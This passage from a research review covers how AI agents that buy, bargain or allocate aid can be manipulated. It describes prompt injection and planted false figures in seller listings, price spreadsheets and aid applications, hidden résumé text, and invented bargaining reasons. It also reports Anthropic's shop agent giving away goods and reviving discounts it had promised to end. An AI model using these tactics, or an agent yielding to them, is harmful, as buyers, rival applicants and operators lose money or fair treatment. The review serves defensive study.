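| GPT-4.1 (2025) | Little effect | Little effect |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (2025) | Little effect | Some effect from the stronger version, with restaurants |
| GPT-4o (2024) | Some increase in payments to the manipulator | Often captured all payments |
| GPT-OSS-20B (2025) | Clear increase from credentials and social proof | Often captured all payments |
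| Qwen3-4B-2507 (2025) | Clear increase from credentials and social proof | Often captured all payments |
| Qwen3-14B (2025) | Too few completed purchases to judge | Too few completed purchases to judge |

Microsoft Research's own summary, *Magentic Marketplace*, differs from the paper in places. It describes Claude Sonnet 4 as completely resistant to manipulation, but the paper reports that result for Sonnet 4.5, which is also the model in the summary's chart. One caption also describes GPT-4.1 as much more vulnerable than Gemini 2.5 Flash, while the paper finds the two similarly resilient, so it is safer not to rank them.

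The samples were also small. The paper scores payments out of 3 and averages over five runs, so each average probably comes from 15 purchases at most. A single purchase would then change the average by 0.2. Under the stronger injection, the average for Gemini 2.5 Flash fell to 1.6, which apparently means that honest restaurants received 8 of the 15 payments. Small differences between models may be due to chance, but a tactic that captures every payment is clearly effective.

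An invented award is a false factual claim, so even an agent that ignored wording could believe it. But the customers had asked for particular items and extras at the lowest price, so even a genuine award should not have affected the choice. An assistant that paid more often because of an award had strayed from its task. The warnings about rivals are harder to judge, since a sensible buyer who believed a restaurant's food was contaminated would eat elsewhere.

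One way to deter false claims is to have sellers stake money on them. Lei, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets*, used GPT-4o for every buyer and seller in another simulated market. Sellers misstated the quality of their goods when only customer ratings restrained them. They did so less when they could back a claim with a deposit that a buyer could win by proving the claim false. Suppose a seller saves s by passing off poor goods as good ones, the deposit is E, and buyers successfully challenge a share c of false claims. Lying about a guaranteed product then pays only if s is greater than cE. With a $10 deposit and a $4 saving, lying loses money only if buyers successfully challenge more than 40% of false claims. The deposits were optional, so the scheme also depends on buyers being wary of sellers who don't post one. It could deter false claims that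 a buyer can check, such as an invented award, but not subjective ones, such as a boast about bold flavours.

#### Competition among sellers

Bansal and colleagues set out to compare manipulation in markets with high and low competition, but they report results only for markets with high competition, so their experiment can't show whether competition among sellers makes manipulation more or less effective. In the résumé experiments, an injected sentence lost its advantage as more candidates used it. The same might happen if every restaurant claimed an award, but the published results don't cover that case.

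In tests without manipulation, the researchers varied how many businesses an assistant saw, and more choice led to worse purchases. Increasing the search results from 3 to 100 reduced customers' total gain by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on minimal reasoning and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few of the businesses they saw, so adding bidders doesn't guarantee that an agent will compare them.

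Assistants also tended to accept the first offer they received. First offers won 60% to 100% of the time, while third offers almost never won with most models. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which resisted manipulation best, took the first offer in 93% of cases in one test and in all cases in another. A business could therefore beat a better rival by replying faster. Manipulative text might add to this advantage, because a business whose description persuades an assistant to contact it first can make its offer sooner.

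### Three offers for cloud hosting

Models from 2026 recognise many crude prompt injections, but an informal test in ShiftMag's *AI agents aren’t safe from prompt injection, and spreadsheets prove it* (2026) suggests that they can still choose the wrong supplier. Claude Sonnet 5 received a price spreadsheet for each of three invented cloud-hosting companies and had to pick the offer that would cost least over the long term. It chose correctly when none of the files had been manipulated.

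The author then had Claude Opus write hidden instructions for the most expensive company's file. The instructions cited an invented pricing regulation and imitated system messages. Even on a low reasoning setting, Sonnet 5 noticed the hidden text and warned the user about it. It took the prices from the real tables and again chose the cheapest offer.

The next version contained no instructions. The author listed the expensive company's prices in a form that could not be compared with the other two offers without one further figure, and planted a false value for that figure in the file. The visible prices were correct, but the false value made the offer look about a fifth cheaper than it was. Sonnet 5 chose that offer, as did Opus 5 on its highest effort setting.

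This is an injection of false data. The models resisted a planted command but accepted a planted number because such numbers belong in a price list. A model's resistance to commands is therefore weak evidence that it will check a figure supplied by a bidder. The buyer could have prevented this attack by providing the figure herself or telling the model to get it from an independent source.

The format of the answer also affected whether the user could spot the error. The required structure left no room for comments. Opus 5 usually added a note about the figure it had used anyway, but Sonnet 5 mostly kept to the structure and left the figure out. Asking the models to screen the files beforehand helped only briefly. Sonnet 5 passed the false figure as safe. Opus 5 flagged it because it was invisible, but a less conspicuous version then got past Opus 5 and still won the comparison.

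ShiftMag describes one task with three offers and doesn't report how often each attack succeeded over repeated runs. The accompanying test files also cover two GPT-5.6 models, but the article gives no results for them. The author could revise the file after every failure. A bidder could do that only by guessing which model the buyer uses and practicing on it. The agent recommended a supplier but didn't pay anyone, so the only harm in this test was a bad choice of supplier.

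### Applications for municipal aid

A larger study with 2026 models, *Indirect Prompt Injection in Municipal Document-Processing Copilots* (Cisneros-González, Ondiviela García and Sánchez-Soriano, 2026), found a similar difference between commands and false figures. It tested an assistant that prepares case files for a council official, using the real rules of three municipal schemes: a housing allowance for young people, a grant to help small businesses adopt digital technology, and emergency social aid. The paper lists eProcurement among its keywords, but none of the documents was a supplier's bid.

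The assistant read a form with attached documents, summarised the case, extracted the key data, sent the file to a department, and checked the applicant against the scheme's criteria. It then suggested whether the applicant was eligible, but the official would make the decision. The researchers ran it on 6 August 2026 with four models: DeepSeek V4 Flash, Qwen3.7 Flash, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and Mistral Small.

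Each attack started from an application that didn't meet the criteria. The attacker's text could appear in free-text answers, form fields, the body of an attachment, table cells, hidden text or metadata. The official values on the form stayed correct, so an attack worked only if the model gave more weight to the planted text than to those values. The study defines indirect prompt injection as instructions hidden in documents, but some of its attacks use plausible false values with no instructions.

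The study compared four defences with no defence. Marking inserts symbols throughout the applicant's text to signal that it is untrusted. Delimiting encloses that text and tells the model which instructions take priority. Screening uses a simple filter to remove suspicious passages before the model reads them. The fourth defence combined the other three. The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded, out of 100 for each aim and 600 in the last row:

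| Attacker's aim | No defence | Marking | Delimiting | Screening | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Win an unjustified eligibility proposal | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Mark unmet requirements as met | 6 | 7 | 6 | 6 | 7 |
| Falsify the case summary | 8 | 3 | 6 | 8 | 5 |
| Send the file to the wrong place | 38 | 33 | 26 | 2 | 2 |
| Extract internal decision rules | 17 | 13 | 15 | 5 | 0 |
| Insert fraudulent payment or contact details | 26 | 13 | 12 | 6 | 0 |
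| All attacks | 15.8 | 11.5 | 10.8 | 5.3 | 2.3 |

The top row matters most to an allocator. None of the 100 undefended attacks got a model to make an unjustified proposal that the applicant was eligible, and only 5 of 500 did so across all conditions. The written criteria probably helped, because the model could compare a declared income with a fixed limit. Suppliers' method statements offer fewer fixed criteria to check, so the same models might be easier to sway when comparing them.

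The low rate is also uncertain because of how success was measured. A second language model, GPT-5.6 Terra, helped decide which attacks had succeeded. It agreed well with human annotators overall, but the raw agreement was only 68% on the eligibility attacks.

Applicants can also influence the decision indirectly by corrupting the evidence that the official reads. Attacks on the summary and the list of requirements succeeded less often than most others, but the defences barely reduced their success rate. Cisneros-González and colleagues inspected the successful attacks on summaries and found that most replaced a true value, such as the applicant's income, with a plausible false one. Explicit commands to alter the record tended to fail, or the model reported the discrepancy. The researchers hypothesise that the defences look for text that resembles an instruction but don't check where a number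 came from. They are cautious about this explanation because few of these attacks succeeded, and their scoring probably overstates how many did.

The attacks that worked best have less to do with who receives aid. Few applicants would want their file sent to the wrong place. Fraudulent payment details can divert money after a sound decision, and the study rates them highest for potential harm. A council could remove much of that risk by paying only accounts it has verified separately, but that check would not correct a false income in the summary.

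Attacks succeeded least often in hidden text and metadata, at 4.7%, compared with 12.5% in visible free text and 11.5% in the body of an attachment. An applicant who hides text from the official therefore seems to lose some influence over the model. Overall success rates also varied widely between models, at 1.9%, 8.3%, 11.5% and 15.1%, but the results don't show which model had which rate.

With no defence in place, the assistant got every criterion, document check and eligibility proposal right in only 80.5% of honest applications. Marking and the combined defence each reduced this to 59.0%, delimiting reduced it to 78.0%, and screening didn't change it. A council that adopted the combined defence would stop most attacks, but its officials would receive many more faulty case files on honest applicants.

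The study was a proof of concept and left out several parts of a working system. The researchers supplied the documents as plain text, so they didn't test how software reads real PDF or Word files. Their attacks came from a fixed list and didn't adapt to the defences, so a real attacker might do better. No officials took part, so the harm ratings describe what could happen if officials acted on the output. An official might notice that a summary contradicts the form, or might be too busy to compare them.

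### Invented reasons for a lower price

Tests that use familiar tactics may also make the strongest models look harder to manipulate than they are. In *Whimsical Strategies Break AI Agents*, Microsoft researchers Huang, Payne and colleagues (2026) had language models invent much stranger tactics, generating about 12 bargaining strategies from each of 2,500 Wikipedia articles on subjects as remote as Soviet history and neural networks. One buyer claimed that a treaty capped the price of coffee, and another claimed that the mathematics of its payment system prevented a higher offer.

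A buyer agent used these strategies on a seller agent with ten coffee beans. The seller valued each bean at $4 and the buyer at $8, so any price in between benefited both. The seller counted as vulnerable if it sold at a loss, for less than $4 a bean. In 1,000 rounds without these strategies, GPT-5.1 (2025) bargaining against itself never sold at a loss. With them, it did so in 0.5% of rounds. The rate was 0.2% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 17.1% for the much smaller Qwen3-4B.

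These percentages probably miss most of the effect on price. A seller that would have asked for $6 but accepts $4.10 because of an invented treaty loses nearly all its profit, yet the sale still counts as a success in the experiment. On the other hand, the published baseline is for GPT-5.1, so some of Qwen3-4B's losses may be due to ordinary bad bargaining.

The sellers resisted standard tactics, including appeals to authority. Huang and colleagues suspect that strange tactics worked because developers train and test models mainly on manipulation that would fool people. If so, an agent that resists false awards and fake urgency in a test could still accept a reason that no human buyer would take seriously. The experiment had only one buyer and one seller, so it shows how an agent can lose money on a deal but not how it chooses between suppliers.

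### A shop run by Claude

*Project Vend* describes how Anthropic had its model Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month in 2025. Staff could bargain with the model over real goods. The shop was a refrigerator with some baskets and a tablet for payment. The model, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices and answered customers on the office messaging system. Andon Labs, an AI safety evaluation company, handled the physical work.

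Staff talked Claudius into issuing many discount codes, and other customers used those codes to argue their prices down. Claudius also gave some goods away, including a bag of crisps and a tungsten cube. An employee pointed out that a 25% staff discount made little sense when nearly all its customers were staff. Claudius agreed and announced that it would end discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

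The shop also lost money for reasons other than manipulation. Claudius priced metal cubes without checking their cost, and it failed to pursue an offer of $100 for soft drinks that it could have bought for $15. Anthropic suggests that training the model to be a helpful assistant had made it too willing to grant requests. Setting prices was part of its job, so the discounts were bad decisions but not unauthorised ones. The customers also weren't competing with each other as applicants do, because a discount for one didn't usually mean a refusal for another.

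A December follow-up, Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), covers a second phase with Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5. Claudius could now see what it had paid for each item and had better tools for research and keeping track of customers. Anthropic also added a second agent to act as chief executive and approve financial decisions. Discounts then fell by about 80% and giveaways by half, and weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared.

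Some of the generosity took other forms, as the chief executive tripled the number of refunds and doubled the number of store credits. It refused more than 100 requests for lenient treatment of customers but approved about eight times as many. It ran on the same model as Claudius, and Anthropic found that it shared many of the same weaknesses. An organisation that uses one language model to check another's choice of supplier could have the same problem if both accept the same arguments.

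No one can tell from the figures which change improved the business, because Anthropic replaced the model, tools and instructions at various points, and staff grew tired of pressing for discounts. Requiring Claudius to look up prices and delivery times before answering seems to have helped most, but Anthropic didn't run a second shop without that rule for comparison.

Anthropic then handed control of Claudius to reporters at the Wall Street Journal, who tried the set-ups from both phases. Anthropic reports that they found creative ways to get free goods. Huang and colleagues, summarising the newspaper's account, mention a PlayStation that reporters claimed to need for marketing, snacks supposedly for a company event, and forged official documents. The agent gave away snacks and accepted deals at a loss. Neither summary gives the number of failed attempts, so these examples do not show how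 often such manipulation succeeds.

Unlike the experiments with matched résumés, an uncontrolled trial can't measure the effect of one sentence. Its advantage is that people can try anything, learn from one another, and return the next day with a different story. In a simulation, the researchers choose the tactics and decide what counts as a failure. Bansal and colleagues could record only whether a manipulative business got paid, and a study that counted only discounts would have missed the rise in refunds.

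When the shop held a vote on a name for its chief executive agent, a staff member claimed, without evidence, that an entire part of the company had backed one proposal. Claudius accepted the claim, then mistook the vote for an election to the position itself and announced that a human employee named Mihir had been elected to run the business. Anthropic's staff had to restore the agent they had appointed.

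## Experiments with flattery, claimed authority and urgency in requests for scarce resources

Claudius's mistake was to accept, without evidence, a staff member's claim that a whole part of the company backed one proposal. If the claim had been true, it would have been a good reason to count those votes. Claims of urgency and authority in requests for aid are difficult for the same reason: they may be false, but they matter if they are true. A tenant who writes that she will lose her home on Friday may be exaggerating, or she may be giving the charity the most important fact about her case. A model that favours urgent requests may therefore be responding correctly.

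Flattery is easier to study than urgency or claimed authority, because a compliment to the charity's staff contains no information about the applicant's need. Any advantage it brings is therefore a failure of content invariance. Claims of urgency or authority can contain relevant information, so researchers have to separate that information from the pressure the claims put on the reader.

### How to separate persuasion from information

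Suppose Grace and Hamid each ask a council's hardship fund for £900 to clear their rent arrears, and the fund can help only one of them. Researchers write two versions of Grace's request and keep Hamid's the same. In the plain version, Grace says that she owes the rent and can't pay it. The urgent version adds that she will lose her home unless she gets the money by 20 November.

Her landlord's letter, which is in the file, also has two versions. One gives 20 November as the date of an eviction hearing, and the other mentions only the arrears. The model chooses between Grace and Hamid many times for each combination. These invented results give the share of decisions in Grace's favour:

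| Grace's request | Letter gives the hearing date | Letter mentions only the arrears |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 60% | 40% |
| Urgent | 62% | 58% |

With the plain request, a documented deadline raises Grace's chances from 40% to 60%. The fund wants the model to use this information. When the letter already gives the date, the urgent sentence adds no new fact, so the 2 points it adds are an effect of wording. Without the date in the letter, the same sentence raises her chances by 18 points, so a deadline that Grace only claims helps her almost as much as one she can document. A researcher who tested only letters that give the date would miss this and conclude that the model was hard to manipulate.

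Let N be Grace's need, D the documents in her file and w the wording of her request. The wording tells the model nothing more about her need if

P(N | D, w) = P(N | D)

The urgent sentence nearly meets this condition when the letter gives the date. Without the date, the sentence may still be informative, because some people who claim a deadline have one. If half of such claims are true, about 10 of the 18 points are reasonable and the other 8 excessive. The fund could estimate the share of true claims by checking a sample of past ones, although more people would probably invent deadlines once they learned that claiming one helped.

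The same design works for claimed authority. Researchers can compare an application that includes a doctor's letter of support with one in which the applicant only says that her doctor supports it.

Existing studies contain parts of this design. *Position is Power* (2025), which examines how system prompts can bias models, includes allocation cases that list urgency as a separate attribute. In an insurance claim, for example, the researchers can change the urgency from "Standard" to "Immediate" and nothing else. This tests how a model responds to urgency as a fact about the case, not to urgent language.

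*Sense and Sensitivity* (2026), a benchmark for medical triage, instead uses a language model to rewrite patients' messages in a more emphatic or more hesitant tone. For the hesitant version, the model is told to add a few words such as "maybe" without altering the clinical facts. Even this doesn't completely separate wording from information, because a patient who says she may have a fever gives weaker evidence of it than a patient who says she has one.

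### Aid requests that give different causes of need

The experiment closest to the hardship fund varies what applicants claim, not how they say it. *FairFund-Bench* (Lukk, 2026) had 14 models divide $10,000 among people asking for help with medical bills, rent or education. The models included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, both from 2026. Each request had a fixed opening and closing, and a middle paragraph that gave one of five accounts of how the need arose. In one rent scenario, the accounts included being laid off after months of weak sales, quitting to look for better work, and losing the job because of drinking.

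Applicants who blamed outside causes received $469 more on average than those who blamed their own choices. Applicants with a stigmatised cause, such as drinking, received $795 more if they also described a step to fix the problem, such as starting treatment. The 95% confidence interval for that difference is wide, from $355 to $1,234. Bundles used to compare causes probably held five requests, one for each account, so an equal share would have been $2,000.

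No applicant attached evidence, so these sums show how much money an applicant can gain from an unverified claim. Someone who had not started treatment could have gained several hundred dollars by saying they had. A fund could catch that lie by asking for proof, but the benchmark doesn't test whether proof would have changed the models' decisions.

The pattern matches survey research on whom the public considers deserving. The larger models mostly followed it more closely. On a scale where higher scores mean a closer match, Gemini 2.5 Pro (2025) scored 1.33 and Opus 4.6 scored 1.30, against 0.46 for the small Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. More capable models are therefore not necessarily less responsive to an applicant's story. Lukk doesn't consider a high score inherently good, and is concerned that models may penalise people for stigmatised causes of need.

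According to the same theory, people also judge claimants by their attitude, including whether they seem grateful. Thanking the reader is an obvious form of flattery in a request for aid, but Lukk gave every request a similar grateful closing, so the benchmark can't show whether thanks bring in more money. The benchmark doesn't vary urgency either. Lukk wrote the requests by hand partly because real crowdfunding appeals differ in length, complexity and urgency all at once.

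#### When a model may recognise the test

Lukk's results also suggest that obvious comparisons can make models look more even-handed than they are. When requests differed only in names that signalled race or gender, the typical model gave everyone the same amount in every case. When Lukk also gave the claimants different stories, which made the comparison harder to spot, equal splits fell to 2% of cases for race and 28% for gender. The average gap between white and other claimants rose from $36 to $121.

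The models may have recognised that they were being tested for bias. If so, two copies of Grace's request that differ by one urgent sentence could also look like a test. This problem may be limited to race and gender, though, because models rarely split the money equally when only the cause of need differed. Researchers could guard against this problem by writing several different but equally serious requests and adding the urgent sentence to each in turn.

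### Pressure on a model that distributes work

*Social Welfare Function Leaderboard* (Shi, Ma and colleagues, October 2025) introduced a benchmark in which a model plays the mayor of a small town and assigns tasks to 12 residents, who are smaller language models of varying ability. A resident earns a commission for every task it receives, whether or not it succeeds, so the tasks are the scarce resource. Each of the 63 simulations has 50 tasks but lasts about 100 rounds, because the mayor can reassign a task when a resident fails.

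Efficiency is the return on investment:

ROI = Σr / Σc

Here r is the reward for a correct answer, and c is the cost of producing an answer, based on its length and the speed of the resident that wrote it. Fairness is 1 − G, where G is the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality. If resident i receives xᵢ tasks, there are n residents, and x̄ is the average number of tasks,

G = Σᵢ Σⱼ |xᵢ − xⱼ| / (2n²x̄)

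If k of the 12 residents share all the work equally and the rest get none, fairness is k/12. A score of 0.5 is therefore as unequal as six residents splitting all the work equally. Each simulation's overall score is fairness times efficiency, so a mayor can't do well by ignoring either.

This fairness measure gives higher scores to more equal distributions and doesn't account for need, so a charity that gave its only grant to the neediest applicant would get close to the lowest possible score.

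Shi and colleagues then added short passages to the mayor's instructions. One promised that fairness would strengthen the mayor's position, and another threatened dismissal for unfairness. Two softer passages appealed to justice and to the team's shared values. The table gives fairness for nine of the ten models they tested this way:

| Model (2025) | No added passage | Promise | Threat |
|---|---|---|---|
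| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.48 | 0.63 | 0.70 |
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 | 0.59 | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.44 | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.49 |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 0.41 | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| Grok 4 | 0.62 | 0.69 | 0.68 |
| Hunyuan-TurboS | 0.45 | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| Kimi K2 | 0.64 | 0.78 | 0.76 |
| o3 | 0.43 | 0.48 | 0.45 |

Claude Sonnet 4 changed the most. The threat made its allocation more equal, moving it from about what it would be if six residents shared all the work to about what it would be if eight or nine did. Gemini 2.5 Pro hardly responded to the promise. Across all ten models, the promise and the threat each raised fairness by 0.08 on average, but they lowered efficiency by 7.3 and 6.3 points respectively, from an average of about 54. The softer passages raised fairness by only 0.02 to 0.03.

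The table leaves out DeepSeek-V3.1, whose published fairness figures probably record inequality by mistake. They show fairness falling under both the promise and the threat, but the model's overall scores and efficiency imply that fairness rose.

The added text came from the operator's side, not from an applicant, and the residents could not plead for work. The promise and the threat both began with an order to be fair, so the model received a new goal along with the pressure. Shi and colleagues did not test the order on its own, but the softer passages, which lacked it, had much less effect. This suggests that the order may explain much of the change.

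Changing the response format could shift allocations as much as persuasion did. Hunyuan-TurboS's fairness fell from 0.45 to 0.26 when the researchers told it to explain each choice in one short sentence. This instruction applied no social pressure, so these models' sensitivity to instructions isn't specific to persuasion.

The benchmark also has some bearing on claimed authority, because the mayor sees a profile of each resident's results on standard tests. Grok 4 kept giving tasks to residents with strong profiles. The number of tasks residents received correlated at 0.88 with their profiles but only 0.26 with the returns they produced. For DeepSeek-V3-0324, the correlations were 0.56 with profiles and 0.76 with returns. The researchers supplied the profiles, so no resident had inflated one. However, an allocator that gives credentials more weight than results could be slow to notice an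 inflated profile.

### Framing in games about dividing money

The Federal Reserve staff working paper *What Do LLMs Want?* (Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues, 2026) provides cleaner evidence that how a choice is presented matters, though its setting is less like a job or grant application. In the paper, open-weight models play the dictator game, in which Player A offers Player B a share of a pot of money. If B rejects the offer, A keeps the whole pot, so a Player A who cares only about money offers nothing.

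The researchers described the game in three ways. They asked the model to advise Player A, told it to take the role of Player A in a story about two players, or addressed it directly as a player. These are the approximate offers from their regression estimates, for prompts that didn't ask for an explanation:

| Model | Adviser to A | Takes A's role | Addressed directly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 1% | 44% | 16% |
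| Mistral Small 3.2 | 6% | 51% | 29% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 1% | 45% | 46% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 2% | 2% | 20% |
| OLMo 2 | 53% | 54% | 51% |
| Gemma 3 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The size of the pot made no meaningful difference, but for some models the assigned role moved the offer from almost nothing to about half. Part of this may be sensible, because an adviser to Player A has a reason to protect A's money, whereas A is free to be generous. The last two columns differ mainly in wording, because the model plays the same part in both. Addressing the model directly made the Mistral models less generous and Maverick more generous, so an applicant could not rely on it to have the same effect across models.

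In another version, the researchers presented the game as a currency trade. A trader could offer an institutional buyer a discount of p, but would get the full price if the buyer refused. Someone who cares only about money still does best by offering nothing, and both Llama 4 models now did that.

Cook and colleagues suggest that the new version worked partly because it stopped models from recalling research on the original game. But the new version also changed a relevant circumstance. Two people dividing a pot may expect to share it, while a financial institution has no obvious claim to a discount, and many people would also treat the two cases differently. Reframing a problem, like adding an urgent sentence, can change the information in it even when the payoffs stay the same.

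In this game, the model divides money between itself (or the player it represents) and one other player. Nobody applies for the money, and the model never has to choose between two people who both want help. The researchers also wrote all the framings, so the results are more direct evidence of how an operator or experimenter can influence a model than of how an applicant can.

#### A fairness audit of models as recipients

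In *Fair Like Us?*, a September 2026 audit, Han, Hosseini and colleagues put models in the position of a recipient. Each model received a share of ten items that four people had divided, and judged whether its share was acceptable or it would rather swap with someone else. The only wording the audit tests is that of the researchers' question.

People accepted their share 73% of the time when asked whether it was acceptable, but kept it only 31% of the time when offered a swap. For GPT-5.6 Terra (2026), the figures were 30% and 26%. DeepSeek-R1 (2025) instead rose from 25% to 46%. Han and colleagues argue that these are different decisions rather than two wordings of the same one. Even replacing "acceptable" with "fair" made models approve fewer shares, although the most advanced reasoning models changed less.

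Changing the story had less effect. The researchers replaced pirates with refugees and treasure with disaster-relief supplies, and with few exceptions this did not consistently raise or lower the models' judgements, so a dramatic setting doesn't always influence a model. But the recipients had no stated needs, so the audit can't show what would happen if one claimed to need the supplies more urgently than the others.

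### Why compliance is different from favouring an applicant

*Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests* (Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues, 2026) provides stronger evidence that models respond to social pressure. In 126,000 conversations, three reasoning models from 2025 (Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash) received requests that they are supposed to refuse. Familiar persuasion techniques, including claimed authority and praise, raised average compliance to 51.3%, from 35.3% for control prompts of similar length, tone and context.

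The compliance study gave the model no rival request to compare with the persuasive one. The model could comply without turning anyone down, whereas an allocator that favours one applicant also has to reject another.

How much the effect would matter in a competition depends on how the allocator works. Suppose Grace and Hamid submit equally strong requests, but only Grace uses persuasion. If a model judged the requests separately, approved hers 51.3% of the time and his 35.3% of the time, and drew lots when it approved both, Grace would win about 42% of the time, Hamid about 26%, and neither about 32%. Her advantage could be much smaller if the model instead read both requests together and compared them against written criteria.

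Tests that use objectionable requests could also understate how much persuasion affects allocation, because developers train models to refuse such requests and persuasion has to overcome that training. Choosing Grace over an equally needy Hamid breaks no rule, so a model may need less persuasion to do it. However, the effect could be weaker in allocation for a different reason. Models give in to persistent users partly to satisfy the person in the conversation, whereas an allocator usually works for a fund and reads applicants' letters as documents.

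### Invented urgency in triage, aid and housing

A brief search found no experiment that added an invented deadline or emergency to requests for medical care, aid or housing and measured who received the scarce good. The claim that invented urgency can sway such decisions is therefore an inference. It has some support, because a sentence of praise moved résumés up DeepSeek-V3.2's rankings and invented awards persuaded some buying agents to buy. But a model swayed by praise may still check whether a deadline is real.

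The nearest medical evidence is about playing down urgency rather than claiming it. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* reports on a consumer health tool that OpenAI launched in January 2026. Clinicians wrote 60 cases, and the researchers presented each under 16 conditions, which gave 960 responses. In some conditions, family or friends played down the patient's symptoms. In borderline cases, this made the recommendation much more likely to change, usually towards less urgent care. The odds ratio was 11.7, which would raise a 5% chance of a change to about 38%, but the estimate is imprecise (95% confidence interval 3.7 to 36.6).

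If playing down symptoms can make care seem less urgent, exaggerating them might make it seem more urgent, though one effect may be larger than the other. The tool already recommended care that was not urgent enough in 52% of true emergencies, so it may be easier to push toward less urgent care. A relative's opinion can also be real evidence, because the relative may have seen the patient. The tool advised one patient at a time, but if a hospital used a model to assign its last free bed, a patient whose symptoms were exaggerated could get the bed instead of someone sicker.

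Housing would be a practical place to test this. *Street-Level AI* (2025) argues that homelessness services suit research on how models set priorities because they have standard tools for assessing vulnerability, extensive real data and human decisions for comparison. Researchers could add an unsupported deadline to a household's statement, keep its vulnerability score fixed, and count how often the model ranks it above a household with a higher score. They would also need to include households with documented deadlines, because a model that ignored every deadline would handle the unsupported ones correctly but fail families about to be evicted.

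## What is known of hidden text in real applications

Researchers wrote most of the manipulative text in these experiments, so the results don't show how often real applicants try anything similar. Hidden text is much easier to count in real applications than flattery or invented urgency, because software can compare the words stored in a file with the words visible on the page. Most of the available figures are therefore about hidden text, and most come from hiring.

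### The hireEZ résumés

The largest published count is the hireEZ study by Zhang and colleagues, which covers 196,682 résumés with names and contact details removed. One dataset, Applicant Match, contains 83,277 résumés from a hireEZ product that matches candidates with jobs, sampled at about 5,000 a month from July 2024 to November 2025. The other dataset contains 113,405 résumés from several providers of applicant-tracking systems (ATS) and runs from July 2019 to December 2025.

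The researchers built two detectors and ran both on GPT-5 (2025). One, the Hybrid Cascade Detector, first uses fixed rules to search the PDF for text that a reader would struggle to see, such as text that is tiny or almost the same colour as the background. About 2% of résumés contain such text. GPT-5 then reads only the flagged passages and decides whether each one is an attempt to influence screening or a formatting accident.

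The Visual Discrepancy Analyzer gives GPT-5 pictures of the pages and all the text that software extracts from the file. GPT-5 looks for extracted words that are missing from the pictures and judges whether someone hid them on purpose. This method could catch tricks that no rule anticipates, but it takes about 25 seconds per résumé, versus 1.35 seconds for the cascade. It also timed out on some long résumés and sometimes flagged visible text as hidden.

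Zhang and colleagues therefore used the cascade for the full count. It flagged 2,030 résumés: 993 from Applicant Match (1.19% of that dataset) and 1,037 from the ATS data (0.91%). The data don't include hiring decisions, so the researchers couldn't determine whether the hidden text helped any of these candidates.

### How accurate the 1% estimate is

Both detectors returned valid results for 62,029 of the Applicant Match résumés. The researchers then reviewed some of these by hand. They counted a flagged passage as a true case if it was really in the file, was hard or impossible to see, and looked like a deliberate attempt to influence screening. The last column of the table scales their findings up to each whole group:

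| Which detector flagged the résumé | Résumés | Reviewed by hand | True cases found | Estimated true cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 517 | 100 | 100 | 517 |
| Only the cascade | 276 | 100 | 60 | 166 |
| Only the visual analyzer | 85 | 85 | 41 | 41 |
| Neither | 61,151 | 100 | 0 | 0, but possibly up to about 1,800 |

Zhang and colleagues call their 1% a conservative lower bound, because any hidden text the cascade missed would raise it. But the cascade also flags innocent résumés, often because of decorative text or watermark fragments. It flagged 793 résumés in this group, which had only about 724 true cases (the sum of the table's first three rows), including 41 that the cascade missed. On these figures, the cascade's count is about 10% too high. If 86% of its flags are correct across both datasets, as they were here, the 2,030 flagged résumés include about 1,750 true cases, or 0.9%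 of the total.

The true rate could also be much higher, because both detectors may have missed some résumés with hidden text. The researchers reviewed 100 of the 61,151 résumés that neither detector flagged and found no hidden text. However, if 3% of the unflagged résumés contained it, a random sample of 100 would still include none about 5% of the time. That would add about 1,800 résumés and raise the rate among the 62,029 from 1.2% to about 4%. So 1% is a reasonable best estimate, but the true figure could be slightly lower or several times higher.

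The estimate covers résumés that contain manipulative hidden text, and some of the candidates may not know the text is there. In *Thwarting Hidden Resume Hacks Targeting AI Hiring Tools*, a Duke University press release (Kingery, 2026), Tianlong Chen, one of the researchers, does not assume malice, because some applicants may have used templates that already contained hidden text. In *Can AI 'prompt-injections' actually help you land a job interview?* (Dodds, 2025), Max Leaming, head of data science at the staffing company ManpowerGroup, suggests that recruiters or résumé-sending services may add the text, since recruiters earn money when an application succeeds.

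Differences between groups of applicants were mostly small. Candidates with master's degrees were flagged slightly more often than those with bachelor's degrees, and managers less often than entry-level candidates and executives. People with PhDs had the lowest rate, just under 0.6%, but that figure is based on only 12 flagged résumés across the two datasets. The comparisons use the cascade's flags without correcting for false alarms, so a profession in which decorative layouts are common could look more manipulative than it is.

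### Hidden keywords and hidden commands

Data injection made up 90.5% of the flagged résumés in the Applicant Match dataset and 95.7% in the ATS dataset. Candidates most often hid lists of skills. Others hid descriptions of past work, qualifications, or requirements copied from a job advertisement. Nobody checked whether the hidden claims were true, so the study doesn't show which candidates repeated real skills and which invented them.

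Instruction injection accounts for the remaining 9.5% and 4.3%, or about 0.11% of all résumés in the Applicant Match dataset and 0.04% in the ATS dataset. These figures are approximate because a language model sorted the passages into types. About 60% of the injected instructions combined several techniques, and about 28% were simple requests with no attempt at disguise. None resembled the near-gibberish strings that researchers generate by optimising an attack against a particular model.

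Many accounts of the study give a misleading impression of what the hidden text contained. Kingery's summary describes 1% of the résumés as containing "concealed instructions", but by the researchers' classification more than nine in ten of the flagged résumés contained no hidden instructions. The French technology site Clubic reports that 90% of the injections used subtly worded praise, but that 90% was professional content such as lists of skills.

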